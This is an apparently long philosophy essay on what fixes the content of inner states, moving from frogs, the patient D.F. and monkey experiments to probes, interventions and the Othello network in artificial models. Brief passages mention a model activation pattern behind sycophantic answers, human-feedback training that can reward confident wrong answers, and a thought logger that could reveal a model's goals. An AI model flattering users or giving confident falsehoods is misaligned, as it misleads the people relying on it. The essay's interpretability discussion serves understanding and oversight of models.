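A desire picks out one result in the chain that leads from catching a fly to nourishment to offspring. Suppose an animal wants to eat a fly in particular, as a person may want chocolate and not just something sweet. If a belief then makes it shoot out its tongue, Papineau takes this to be the belief that a fly is within reach, because only a fly would satisfy the desire. Without a desire, Papineau thought, nothing made the fly matter more than the nourishment or the offspring.

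The argument works only if the desire has a determinate content independently of the belief. Shojaeenejad points out in *Success Semantics* (2017) that the explanation is otherwise circular. J. T. Whyte tried to avoid the circle by saying that some basic desires are for whatever makes them go away and reinforces the behaviour that led to it. But a good enough imitation would satisfy a desire for chocolate in this sense, even though the person wanted real chocolate. Shojaeenejad therefore starts with desires for experiences, such as a chocolatey taste.

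Papineau starts with the function of a desire. When someone who wants food lifts a spoon to her mouth, her arm moves, food enters her stomach, she digests it, and in the end she may be healthier and have more children. The desire doesn't always produce that arm movement, because if she believed the food was in a cupboard, she would walk across the room. Digestion and the effects that follow it depend on other organs. If she eats and can't digest her meal, her stomach has failed, but her desire has fulfilled its function. That leaves getting food into her stomach as what the desire is for. Papineau takes this idea from Neander, who says that a trait's specific function is the one whose absence would show that this trait, and not some other, had failed.

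Once Papineau had used this idea to give desires their content, there was no obvious reason to use it only for desires. He saw this difficulty in *Is Representation Rife?* (2003), where he says he is no longer sure that only desires can fix an end. The mechanism that turns a frog's head and shoots out its tongue also has a specific function, catching flies. If the frog catches a fly and can't digest it, the catching mechanism hasn't failed. So the signal that guides this mechanism could mean that a fly is there, even if the frog has no desires.

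But he still saw a problem, because the signal also belongs to a larger system that fills the frog's stomach and to one that feeds its blood. In 2003 he concluded that the signal's content depended on which systems we considered. It meant a fly when we considered the catching system, a stomach-filler when we considered the swallowing system as well, and so on. He thought the same about edge detectors in the visual cortex. He still conceded something to attitude dependence, since he allowed that anyone who wanted definite contents could restrict representation to creatures with beliefs and desires.

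In 2016 Papineau dropped his requirement that the frog have desires for its signal to have determinate content. He now says that the signal is a component of the catching system. We can explain how the frog fills its stomach by saying that one part catches the fly and another swallows it, and we don't have to mention the signal until we ask how the catching part works. So the signal has a determinate content, a flying insect in a certain direction. But this content depends on how finely we divide the frog. We could divide the catching system into a part that aims the tongue and a part that shoots it out. If the signal belongs to the aiming part, whose specific function may be just to point the tongue at a target, then perhaps it means only that there is a target. Giving the frog a desire wouldn't obviously settle how to divide it.

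Papineau had also objected to Neander's treatment of the frog. He said that "detecting small dark things" isn't an effect of the frog's visual system. Its effects are things like shooting out the tongue and catching a fly, and a theory of content should explain detection, not assume it. Neander replies that a function can include what a trait responds to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes functions as dispositions that selection favoured, as well as effects. The pupil, for instance, has the function of narrowing *in response to bright light*, and a pupil that narrowed at random wouldn't be doing its job. Papineau anticipated this kind of reply, and asked why we should say that the frog responds to small dark things when we could equally say that it responds to flies. Neander can answer that a fly affects the frog's eye only by being small, dark and moving.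 If that is right, the frog's signal has determinate content without any need for desires, though not the content Papineau now prefers.

Shea replies differently to the 1998 argument, accepting that simple creatures have less determinate contents than we do. He thinks that contents become more definite as a creature puts a state to more uses. Many animals have a system for comparing numbers of things, and they use it to choose between different kinds of collection. In all these uses, the number of items explains the animals' success, rather than the items' total size or kind. If a fish used a similar system only to follow the larger shoal, its states might be about numbers of fish. Papineau says something similar about the kimu, imaginary creatures that climb hills to see red and so avoid their predators. If they also used their vision to find apples and avoid blood, they would represent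 red. So desires may help to make content determinate by putting the same information to many uses, which a creature might also do without desires.

In 2003 Papineau said that even simple inborn drives could count as desires, provided that they combined with sensory states to produce behaviour. The frog does not meet even this requirement, because it seems to have separate channels for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping from threats. Damage to its visual system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others. Papineau's requirement concerns how a creature's parts work together, and it is much weaker than what a philosopher who thinks that content depends on norms of rationality would require.

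### The patient who could post a card

People do have desires, and sometimes their parts seem to disagree with them. The best-known example is a woman whom researchers call D.F. Carbon monoxide poisoning damaged her brain in 1988, and she could no longer recognise shapes by sight. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and two colleagues tested her with a slot set at different angles. When they asked her to turn a card in her hand to match the slot, without reaching toward it, her answers varied widely. When they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it to nearly the right angle, almost as well as healthy people did. She started to turn it as soon as her hand began to move, so she wasn't just feeling for the edges. She also understood the matching task, because she could turn the card correctly to show the angle of a slot she imagined.

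Goodale and Milner concluded that one visual pathway guides actions and another supports conscious perception and recognition, and that only the second was badly damaged in D.F. They attributed information about the slot's orientation to the first pathway, even though D.F. couldn't say what the orientation was. In a later experiment with a T-shaped slot and a matching block, she succeeded on only about half of the trials, and her errors were usually about 90 degrees. We would expect this if the state guiding her hand represented the direction of a straight edge but not the shape of the T.

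Other researchers have disputed how sharp the contrast is. In 2012 Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared D.F.'s earlier results with those of a larger group of healthy people and found that her visually guided movements weren't entirely normal. In the same year Thomas Schenk had her reach for objects that she saw in a mirror. When there was nothing for her fingers to touch at the end of the reach, her grip no longer matched the size of the object, and he argued that she had been relying on touch to make up for poor vision. Goodale, Milner and their colleagues replied that reaching for nothing is a kind of mime, which may use different mechanisms. They later gave her something to touch that was always the same size, so touching it gave her no information about the size of the object in view, and her grip again matched the object she saw. These disputes are mostly about grasping. They make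 it less certain that her visual control of action is intact, but they don't remove the difference between what she could do with the slot and what she could report about it.

Her case is awkward for the view that all content derives from the best interpretation of a person. Lewis's interpreter has to make sense of the path her hand takes. Turning the card to 45 degrees is the best way to post it only if the slot is at 45 degrees, so the interpreter seems to need to attribute to her the belief that it is. But a minute later, when her task is to match the slot's angle instead of posting the card, she tries just as hard and holds the card at some other angle. The interpreter could say that her belief about the slot changes whenever the task does, which is hard to believe. Or he could say that her beliefs and desires explain why she posts the card but not the exact angle of her wrist. That is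 more plausible, but then the angle has to be explained by a state whose content isn't the content of any of her beliefs.

A defender of the whole-first view can accept such a state and say that its content comes from what D.F. is doing. She wanted to post the card, and we call the state accurate because it helped her do so. On this view, the state's content can conflict with her beliefs about the slot but still depends on her desire. McDowell or Hornsby could say instead that the state is only "as if" about orientation, and that D.F. herself responds to the slot, in a way she can't put into words.

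A parts-first theorist will reply that D.F.'s wish to post a card explains why she used a skill she already had. People learn from infancy, by trial and error, to turn their hands to fit what they reach for, whether or not they can describe the angles involved. On Shea's theory, this history could give the state its content before anyone asked D.F. to post anything.

### A signal that the monkeys could do without

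Brain activity that accompanies a task can mislead scientists about content, as Leor Katz and colleagues showed in 2016. Their monkeys watched moving dots, judged the direction of motion and reported it with an eye movement. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fired in a pattern that looked just like the gradual build-up of evidence for a decision, and their firing was strongly correlated with the monkeys' choices. Neurons in another region, MT, responded to the motion itself, and their firing was only weakly correlated with the choices.

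The researchers then used a drug to silence each area in turn. Silencing MT made the monkeys much worse at judging the motion, while silencing LIP left their performance unchanged. Shea takes this result to undermine scientists' widespread assumption that the LIP signal was important. But in a separate task, where the monkeys were free to look at either of two targets, silencing LIP did affect which one they looked at.

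In 2019, however, Yang Zhou and David Freedman reported that silencing LIP made monkeys worse at judging motion when the dots were in the part of the visual field that the silenced cells covered. In 2022 Danique Jeurissen and colleagues found that silencing LIP biased monkeys' decisions at first, but that the bias faded while the area was still silent, presumably because other areas took over. Katz and colleagues had looked for several forms of compensation and found no sign of them. So it is still uncertain whether LIP helps with decisions like these when the brain is working normally.

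The experiment is evidence about whether the brain used the LIP signal to judge the dots. If it didn't, then on Shea's theory the signal didn't represent the evidence about the dots, however closely it followed that evidence, though it might still have represented where to look. A defender of the whole-first view can agree, since on that view a signal can't get content from what the monkey is trying to do if it contributes nothing to it. The experiment therefore counts against inferring a signal's content from its correlation with a task, but it doesn't help us choose between system dependence and attitude dependence.

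### The task and the subject's wishes

In both experiments, the researchers had to know what their subject was trying to do. D.F. held the same card in front of the same slot in both of her tasks, and only the instructions determined whether an angle of 30 degrees was a failed match or a failed posting. Katz and colleagues knew which eye movements were correct because they had trained the monkeys and decided what to reward.

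We can't say that a state in D.F.'s brain is right or wrong about the slot until we know what she wants to do. Supporters of attitude dependence can take this as a sign that the state's content comes from her desires, and that there may be nothing for it to be right or wrong about until she wants something. Parts-first theorists will say that knowing what a subject wants is a quick way to find out which outcomes count as successes. Shea thinks scientists can also learn this from how an animal lives and from what it has evolved and learned to do. They can often notice that behaviour has gone wrong, for instance when an animal dithers or does something plainly harmful, before they know what any of its states represent.

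We could test part of this disagreement by changing what D.F. wants while the slot stays the same. Suppose she is asked to hold the card across the slot, so that it can't go in. No history of selection or learning made this outcome a success, so her wish must be what makes it one. If the same brain activity still varied with the slot's angle, and the same error in it made her miss in both tasks, the best explanation would be that it represents the slot's angle in both. The success of her action would depend on her desire, but the content of the brain activity wouldn't change with it. If the activity instead varied only with how she had to turn her hand in each task, it would look more like an instruction than a report about the slot, and its content would depend much more closely on what she was trying to do.

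That experiment couldn't show what would happen if she had no desires at all. To test that, we need a creature without desires, and the frog may be one. In the 1940s Roger Sperry turned frogs' eyes upside down in their sockets. When a fly was above them, they struck downward, and they never learned to correct the mistake. We might naturally say that a signal that used to mean "up" now occurred when the fly was down. A defender of the whole-first view can answer that we could describe the rewired connections without mentioning meaning. The strongest support for the parts-first view would come from an animal with no beliefs or desires whose errors across many different tasks formed a pattern when we assigned contents to its inner states, but looked unrelated when we described only the wiring. The whole-first view would gain support if very different contents fitted the inner states of every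 such creature equally well, and only animals that act on desires had states with definite contents.

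## What the internal states of artificial networks are about

Researchers can record every internal state of an artificial neural network, set any of them to a chosen value and run the same input again. Sperry could turn a frog's eyes upside down, but he couldn't set the signals behind them in this way. A small network is therefore a good place to test whether a system's errors form a pattern once we assign contents to its inner states, whether or not the system believes or wants anything.

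A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, by weighting and combining numbers from earlier layers. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. Nobody decides in advance what any activation will stand for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read a property of the input from a network's activations. To look for information about cats, they might show the network many pictures, record the activations and train the probe to tell the cat pictures from the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. If two units have activations of 3 and 1, and the probe's weights are 2 and −4, the score is 2, and a positive score might count as "cat". The weights define a direction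 in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far the activations lie in that direction.

A successful probe shows only that the network's activity correlates with the presence of cats. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and observe the output. They might shift the activity along the cat direction while the network processes a picture of a dog, and see whether the network describes a cat.

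Chalmers connects probes and interventions with two principles that theories of content combine in different ways. On the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. On the use principle, a state represents what it directs later processing and behaviour towards. Probes mainly give evidence of what a state correlates with, and interventions give evidence of how the network uses it.

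Evidence that a network uses an internal state can mislead when it covers only a few of the state's effects. In 2022 Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But Chalmers notes that such edits tend to work in only one direction, and the prompt "Rome has a tower called" doesn't produce the Eiffel Tower. He also discusses a pattern of activity that occurs when a model gives sycophantic answers. Such a pattern could help cause flattery without being *about* flattery, just as a person can be a flatterer without having the concept of flattery.

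In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts close relatives of the first two conditions but omits misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. Chalmers thinks a theory of content should be tested on whether it allows for error, but that the possibility of error doesn't help determine what a state's content is. Still, asking what would make a particular state wrong is a good way to find out whether two proposed contents differ.

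### The Othello model

The best-known case, from 2022 and 2023, involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The player then turns over the trapped discs. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and whether a move is legal depends on the colours of other discs.

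Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network of the same type as a language model to continue lists of Othello moves. The lists used 60 symbols, one for each square, and nothing in them indicated that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board at all. The training set contained 20 million games in which a computer had chosen legal moves at random. The network's top prediction was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent of the time afterwards. It hadn't simply memorised games, because when the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and trained a new network on the rest, its error rate on test games with all four openings was still only 0.02 per cent.

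They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, while nonlinear probes, which were small networks, were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. On an untrained network both kinds were wrong about a quarter of the time, so the nonlinear probes' accuracy came partly from what the network had learned in training.

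In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds if each disc is instead labelled by whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| What the probe reads | Kind of probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
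| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99.6% |

A simplified calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let *s* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *s* × *t* = 1. Suppose that the activity supplies only *s* and *t*. A linear probe computes a score of the form *as* + *bt* + *c*, which has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

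- black: *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0
- white: *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0

Adding the two conditions for black gives *c* > 0, and adding the two for white gives *c* < 0, so no choice of weights can meet all four, although *s* alone is enough to tell mine from yours.

Both groups also altered the network's activations. Li and colleagues did so until their probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted each illegal move among the predictions and each legal move missing from them as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. They got a similar result for altered boards that no legal game could produce, and which therefore could not have occurred in training. Nanda and colleagues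 got 0.10 errors just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations at every layer.

So the activity carried information about the board, and the network used it, though perhaps not for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. When most squares are full, a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. But changing the network's internal board state still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to have had more than one way to find legal moves.

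### What later studies found

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how well someone could do without the computation that a probe is supposed to reveal. For Othello, Garg trained classifiers on a record of which player had placed each disc, and left out all the turning over. They identified the colour of a square 80 per cent of the time, while the linear probe for black and white managed only 74 per cent. Since a perfect score is 100 per cent, Garg expresses a probe's result as the share it recovers of the gap between this baseline and perfection:

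(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

The negative result means the linear probe gave no evidence that the network had worked out which discs had turned over. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" gave much stronger evidence, recovering 92 per cent of the gap above a similar baseline.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the original work to seven language models. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in recovering the board without supervision, and very similar board features across the models, so the 2022 result is unlikely to be peculiar to one network. But Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that agreement between models doesn't establish what their states represent. If a state correlates with several things, all seven models may share those correlations. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who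 showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity, and that much of the apparent agreement between models disappeared after correcting for this.

A network trained on games between human experts didn't treat the same board as the same state, according to a study by Vafa and colleagues described in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). It would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to an identical position. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it mostly produced invalid games. The activity of such a network may be more about familiar sequences of moves than about the board. The network trained on random games passed these tests, perhaps because it had no familiar sequences to rely on.

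In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on both ordinary Othello and the same game with the move symbols scrambled. At first, the directions for a given square in the two versions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. A single rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the same treatment. The researchers could also take activity from an ordinary game, rotate it partway through the network and get nearly perfect predictions in the scrambled notation. What the network had learned about the game was therefore largely independent of which symbol named which square.

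### A disc or a list of moves?

On Shea's theory, a network's internal states have content if their correlations with something explain how the network achieves an outcome that training has stabilised. The Othello network was trained to predict the next move, and it does this across an enormous range of games. It therefore seems to have what Shea calls a task function, and we can say this without attributing desires to it.

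The theory also gives a reason to prefer "this disc is mine" to "this disc is black". A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whichever colour they are. To explain the prediction, we also need to know whose turn it is if the state tracks black discs, but not if it tracks the player's own discs. The content that is easier to probe for therefore also gives the better explanation.

It is harder to tell whether the state is about the board or the text. Given the rules, the list of moves determines the position of every disc, so "the disc on C4 is mine" and "this list of moves is one that leaves C4 mine" are true in exactly the same training games. Correlation can't tell us which of these the state represents, so we have to ask how the board contributed to the network's success. The program that generated the games had to keep track of the board to work out which moves were legal, and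 it chose the next move from those. The position therefore helped to cause the move that the network had to predict, which is a good reason to say that the state is about the position and not just the text.

But the position existed only in a computer's memory. Suppose two people play on a real board and one forgets to turn over the disc on C4. Someone types their moves into the network. Its state then matches the position the rules require, not the one on the table. It isn't clear that the state is wrong, because nothing in training made such a mismatch count as a failure. If a researcher instead reverses the state for C4 and the network predicts an illegal move, the error fits Harding's third condition. We can explain the bad prediction by saying that the state misrepresented who owned the disc.

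The symmetry of the Othello board also limits how precise the content can be. Rotating the board by 180 degrees, which takes C4 to F5, leaves the rules and the starting position unchanged, and random play is just as likely to produce a game as its rotated version. Someone could therefore use the symbol for C4 to name F5, and relabel every other square in the same way, without changing anything that matters to training. Only our notation links the state to C4 in particular. A parts-first theorist can accept this and say that the state is about whichever square the symbol names.

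On the whole-first view, the state is about a disc only if the network as a whole has suitable beliefs and desires. An interpreter might credit the network with a desire to continue games legally and a belief about each square. But the network spreads its predictions over the legal moves and doesn't try to win, so the interpreter has much less evidence than in the case of Sally and her tomato. He also can't say which of the two rotated boards the beliefs are about unless he relies on what people mean by "C4". A whole-first theorist might prefer to say that the state gets its content from those people, as the register of Lewis's calculator could get its content from the calculator's designers and users.

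McDowell could say that the content is only "as if", because a program that continues lists of moves doesn't live in an environment as a frog does. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents an analogy that suggests the content is real. While you play Othello indoors, an unseen listener outside calls out legal moves, and you later discover two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that shows your current position. You would naturally conclude that the listener has been using the seeds to follow the game. McDowell could accept this but reply that the seeds mean something because a creature uses them, whereas nobody inside the network is using the activations. But that only shows that nobody in the network understands its states, and a parts-first theorist doesn't think a state needs to be understood by anyone in order to have content.

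Egan would probably describe the network as computing a function from lists of symbols to arrays of numbers, and treat "this disc is mine" as a gloss. The scrambled game fits her view, because the same computation, apart from a rotation, works for two different notations. Nanda and colleagues also seem sympathetic to part of her view. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and contains a neuron whose activation is the square of a distance. They suggest that whether we call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for its square may be "in the eye of the beholder".

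A parts-first theorist can agree that we choose the words, but our interests didn't make the legality of a move depend on whose disc it is. Egan can include that fact in her theory of how the network works, just as she includes facts about light in explaining vision. She and the parts-first theorist would then agree about everything the experiments measured and disagree only about whether those facts amount to content.

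### Words and cities

In a legal game of Othello, the moves determine the position on the board, whereas people often write false sentences about cities. For a model trained only on text, it therefore matters a good deal whether its internal states are about cities or about the words people use for them.

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it can reply in place of one of the islanders. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus can't connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts, because it has never come across one. Some philosophers have answered that a language model might represent colours by having states whose relations mirror the relations between colours, as place cells mirror the layout of a rat's box. In some models, the activity for "violet"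 differs from the activity for "olive" in roughly the way that the colours differ.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iwan Williams argues that this answer is too quick because structural matches are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog wouldn't represent the asteroids. A model's match with colours could also be a side effect of learning word use. If people use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar ways because the colours are similar, a model that had learned only how people use the words would match the colours too.

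He asks whether language models exploit the match between relations among their inner states and relations in the world, the same question Shea asked about the rat's map. For a model to do so, later processing must respond to the relation between the inner states, and success must depend on how well that relation matches the one in the world.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence that processing can respond to such relations. They gave language models an example of a country and its capital, then the name of another country. When that country was Poland, certain layers added a vector to the activity, which moved the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to the activity for China led to "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism. But they showed that something like "capital of" can correspond to a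 step between two states, and that later layers respond to this step.

It is harder to show that success depends on the cities, because the model only receives and produces text. Iwan Williams asks what would happen if Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, but right about which word people were most likely to write next. Whether it has failed depends on whether its task was to name the capital or to predict the next word.

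He uses the model's training to decide. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights according to how much probability the model gave to the piece that came next. If a false sentence is the most likely continuation, training favours the false sentence. For a model with no other training, success therefore means predicting text.

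A language model's task is to predict text, but some of its inner states could be about other things. Shea's charging machine has the task of reaching a charger, but one of its registers is about its own position. A model might likewise predict text by first representing where cities are. Iwan Williams suggests that a model imitating someone bad at geography might start from the true capitals and then change some of them.

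He proposes an experiment to test whether a model does anything like this. Many people associate Australia with Sydney, although its capital is Canberra, so the pattern of real capitals differs from the pattern of words that often occur together. Researchers could adjust one layer's activity to match the real capitals more closely, and separately to match the word pattern more closely. If matching the capitals improved the model's predictions more, this would be evidence that the layer represents capitals. For a model with only pre-training, improving would mean predicting text better, even text that contains mistakes.

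A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to this. They found directions in two language models that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they moved the activity for a city away from its true coordinates, the models got much worse at naming the city's country. Iwan Williams objects that the researchers counted correct answers, though training had rewarded these models only for probable ones, and that they didn't test whether the directions corresponded to patterns of words instead. Garg's baselines suggest that this alternative should be taken seriously. Worldwide, the spelling of place names alone predicts a good deal about where places are, although probes of a model's internal activity do considerably better. Within New York City, however, the probes do about as well as the spelling, so they give no evidence of a map of the city.

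Chalmers mentions that a model's states might also be about the world because the model inherits the meanings of the words in its training text. It may do this by joining in the use of those words, much as someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms. This could give the model's *sentences* a subject matter without any exploited match inside the model. But that content would come from the language's speakers, so a naturalist would still have to explain where the speakers' content comes from.

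### What reward adds

Many chatbots are trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a second network to score answers, and then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. If the raters mark "Warsaw" down because it is no longer the capital, the falsehood of the answer has helped to change the model. Iwan Williams concludes that models trained in this way can have the task of giving true answers, which gives us more reason to expect them to have internal states that are about the world.

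This works only as far as the raters know the truth. Raters who haven't heard about the move to Kraków will still prefer "Warsaw", and they may also prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Training directly stabilises whatever they approve of. Papineau faced the same problem with the student who learned to call a country a democracy whenever her teachers did, but he could appeal to the reasons people had the concept in the first place. A defender of Iwan Williams could similarly say that raters usually approve of true answers because they are true, so truth is part of the causal history even though raters approve some mistakes.

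Developers can also base rewards on something other than opinion, such as whether a program the model has written works when they run it. This strengthens the case for contents beyond text, at least for states that help to predict what programs do. It doesn't automatically strengthen the case for the model's states about Poland, because a reward for working programs doesn't depend on which city is Poland's capital.

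### Neurons and what they carry

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network carry content. The word "feature" can make this dispute easy to confuse with the one about words and cities. Iwan Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people use the word both for a vehicle of content, such as a neuron or a direction inside a model, and for the content itself, meaning something the model responds to, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

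Many researchers think that single neurons make poor vehicles for content because each one responds to several unrelated things. On this view, networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. For example, two neurons could hold three concepts if the concepts' directions were 120 degrees apart. An activity of 1 along one direction would then read as −0.5 along each of the others, since cos 120° = −0.5. This is a lot of interference, but a layer with thousands of neurons has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, which hardly interfere with each other.

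Researchers look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes the activity using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at a time. The results depend partly on the researchers' choices. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones, and nobody has a principled way to decide which set is right. Iwan Williams and colleagues doubt there has to be a single right set. Biologists study both cells and whole organs without asking which is the true division of the body, and different ways of dividing a network may similarly suit different purposes.

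Single neurons may still turn out to be good vehicles. Perhaps most have only one main job, or perhaps a neuron can have several but does only one at a time.

If either of these is true, researchers may find content more easily than they would if every concept were spread over many neurons. But if they found a neuron that was active whenever a text mentioned Warsaw, they would know that the neuron is a vehicle without knowing whether it is about the city or the word. Someone who thinks that only whole creatures have content could accept all their measurements, and so could Egan. The same is true if the vehicles are directions instead, since a direction spread over a thousand neurons can be about a city if a single neuron can.

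The two disputes are connected, however, because we can't count a neuron's jobs without deciding what counts as one job. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes neurons in the Othello model by the arrangements of discs that activate them. Such a neuron might be active when a line of the opponent's discs runs either left or upwards from C4. These conditions look unrelated if we consider only what activates the neuron. But either line can make C4 a legal move, so if the neuron's effect is to make the model more likely to predict C4, it has one job.

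The vehicles researchers find also depend on what they look for. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a model that solves a number puzzle whose rules apply to groups of cells. Probes for the digit in each cell were right only about 80 per cent of the time, while probes for whether a given digit was already somewhere in a group were right every time. Researchers who had looked only for the contents of cells would have concluded that the model represented the puzzle poorly.

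A vehicle may also have parts with contents of their own. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) starts from the observation that squares and colours are distinct concepts in Othello, though most earlier probes had treated each combination separately. If the state for "C4 is mine" combines a part for C4 with a part that also appears in the state for "F5 is mine", researchers could change one part without changing the other. Robert Williams doubted that function could give contents to the components of a perception as well as to the whole. Researchers can test part of that doubt in networks by checking whether swapping a single component changes the prediction only for the square or owner it seems to stand for.

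## Whether a network has beliefs and desires that could fix what its parts mean

If an Othello state combines a part for C4 with a part for "mine", we know which proposition it stands for, but not whether the network believes that proposition, wants it to be true, or is only working out what would follow if it were. Chalmers therefore separates two kinds of research. Conceptual interpretability studies which concepts a system uses, while propositional interpretability studies which propositions it represents and what attitude it has to each.

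Suppose researchers find that a model's states for killing and for humans are both active. The model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if the researchers knew how the concepts fit together, they would still need to know the model's attitude toward what it represents. A model that represents a war breaking out might believe that one has started, have a war as its goal, or be supposing one for the sake of argument. Only the goal would be a reason to shut it down.

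Whether a network has beliefs and desires matters even more to the whole-first view. On that view, if a network lacks them, none of its inner states is about anything, however well a probe can read those states.

### A log of thoughts

Chalmers proposes building a thought logger. It would take in a network's structure, weights and activations, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and print a running list of its attitudes. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. Lewis suggested a similar format for Karl's beliefs and desires. Nobody could in practice have known all the physical facts about Karl, but researchers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a network.

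A complete log of attitudes might be infinite, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or Lima is in France, and any other sentence could replace "Lima is in France". Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at a given time, which should show up in a network's activations, and leaving out the standing ones stored in its weights.

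Existing methods are a long way from identifying a network's beliefs and desires. Chalmers describes probes by Feng and colleagues that pick out names and countries from a model's activity and match them, recording, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. But the researchers had to decide beforehand what kind of proposition to look for. Probes also need examples labeled with the right answers. Researchers can use the facts about Greg to label belief-like states, but to label goals they would already need to know what the network's goals were.

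Whether networks have minds is controversial, so Chalmers allows for generalised propositional attitudes, which a system can have without a mind. His simplest case is a thermostat that represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. A thought logger could record both attitudes even if we hadn't decided whether thermostats have beliefs.

This is sensible for an engineer, but it does little to help the whole-first view. The heating comes on whenever the thermostat represents the room as colder than its goal. An interpreter who watched only the heating could wrongly say that the thermostat represents 50 degrees and aims at 60, and still predict the same behaviour. The metal strip inside rules this out, because it bends by a certain amount at 60 degrees. So the whole thermostat seems to get its "belief" from a part. A network's attitudes can give its parts their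 content only if they are rich enough for an interpreter to work out without first knowing what the parts represent.

### The party planner

Language agents may be the best candidates for having beliefs and desires. These programs give a language model a memory and let it make and carry out plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that language agents have beliefs and desires according to most of the leading theories of belief and desire.

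Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident started with a written backstory, including its goals. The program recorded what the resident observed as a list of English sentences, picked out the ones that mattered, and prompted a language model to draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day. One resident's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked them what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans.

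An interpretationist will find it hard to make sense of those conversations without attributing to the agent the goal of having a party. The agent also has desires according to theories that define a desire as a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true. Representationalists such as Fodor also require inner symbols with the right contents and effects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the sentences in the agent's files are such symbols, and that its language of thought is English.

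They admit that some theories of belief are exceptions. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. Psychofunctionalism defines belief by the role that detailed scientific study shows it plays in human thinking, and a text file may not play that role.

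In reply to Fodor, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the sentences in the files clearly have content because they are English. The weakness that matters more here is that this content comes from English speakers. A naturalist wants to know whether the sentences have any content because of what the *agent* does, and reading them can't settle that.

### Bats in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the sentences a language model produces have no meaning, because meaning requires certain intentions and other attitudes that language models lack. If they are right, the party planner's notes about its neighbours have no content and so can't be beliefs.

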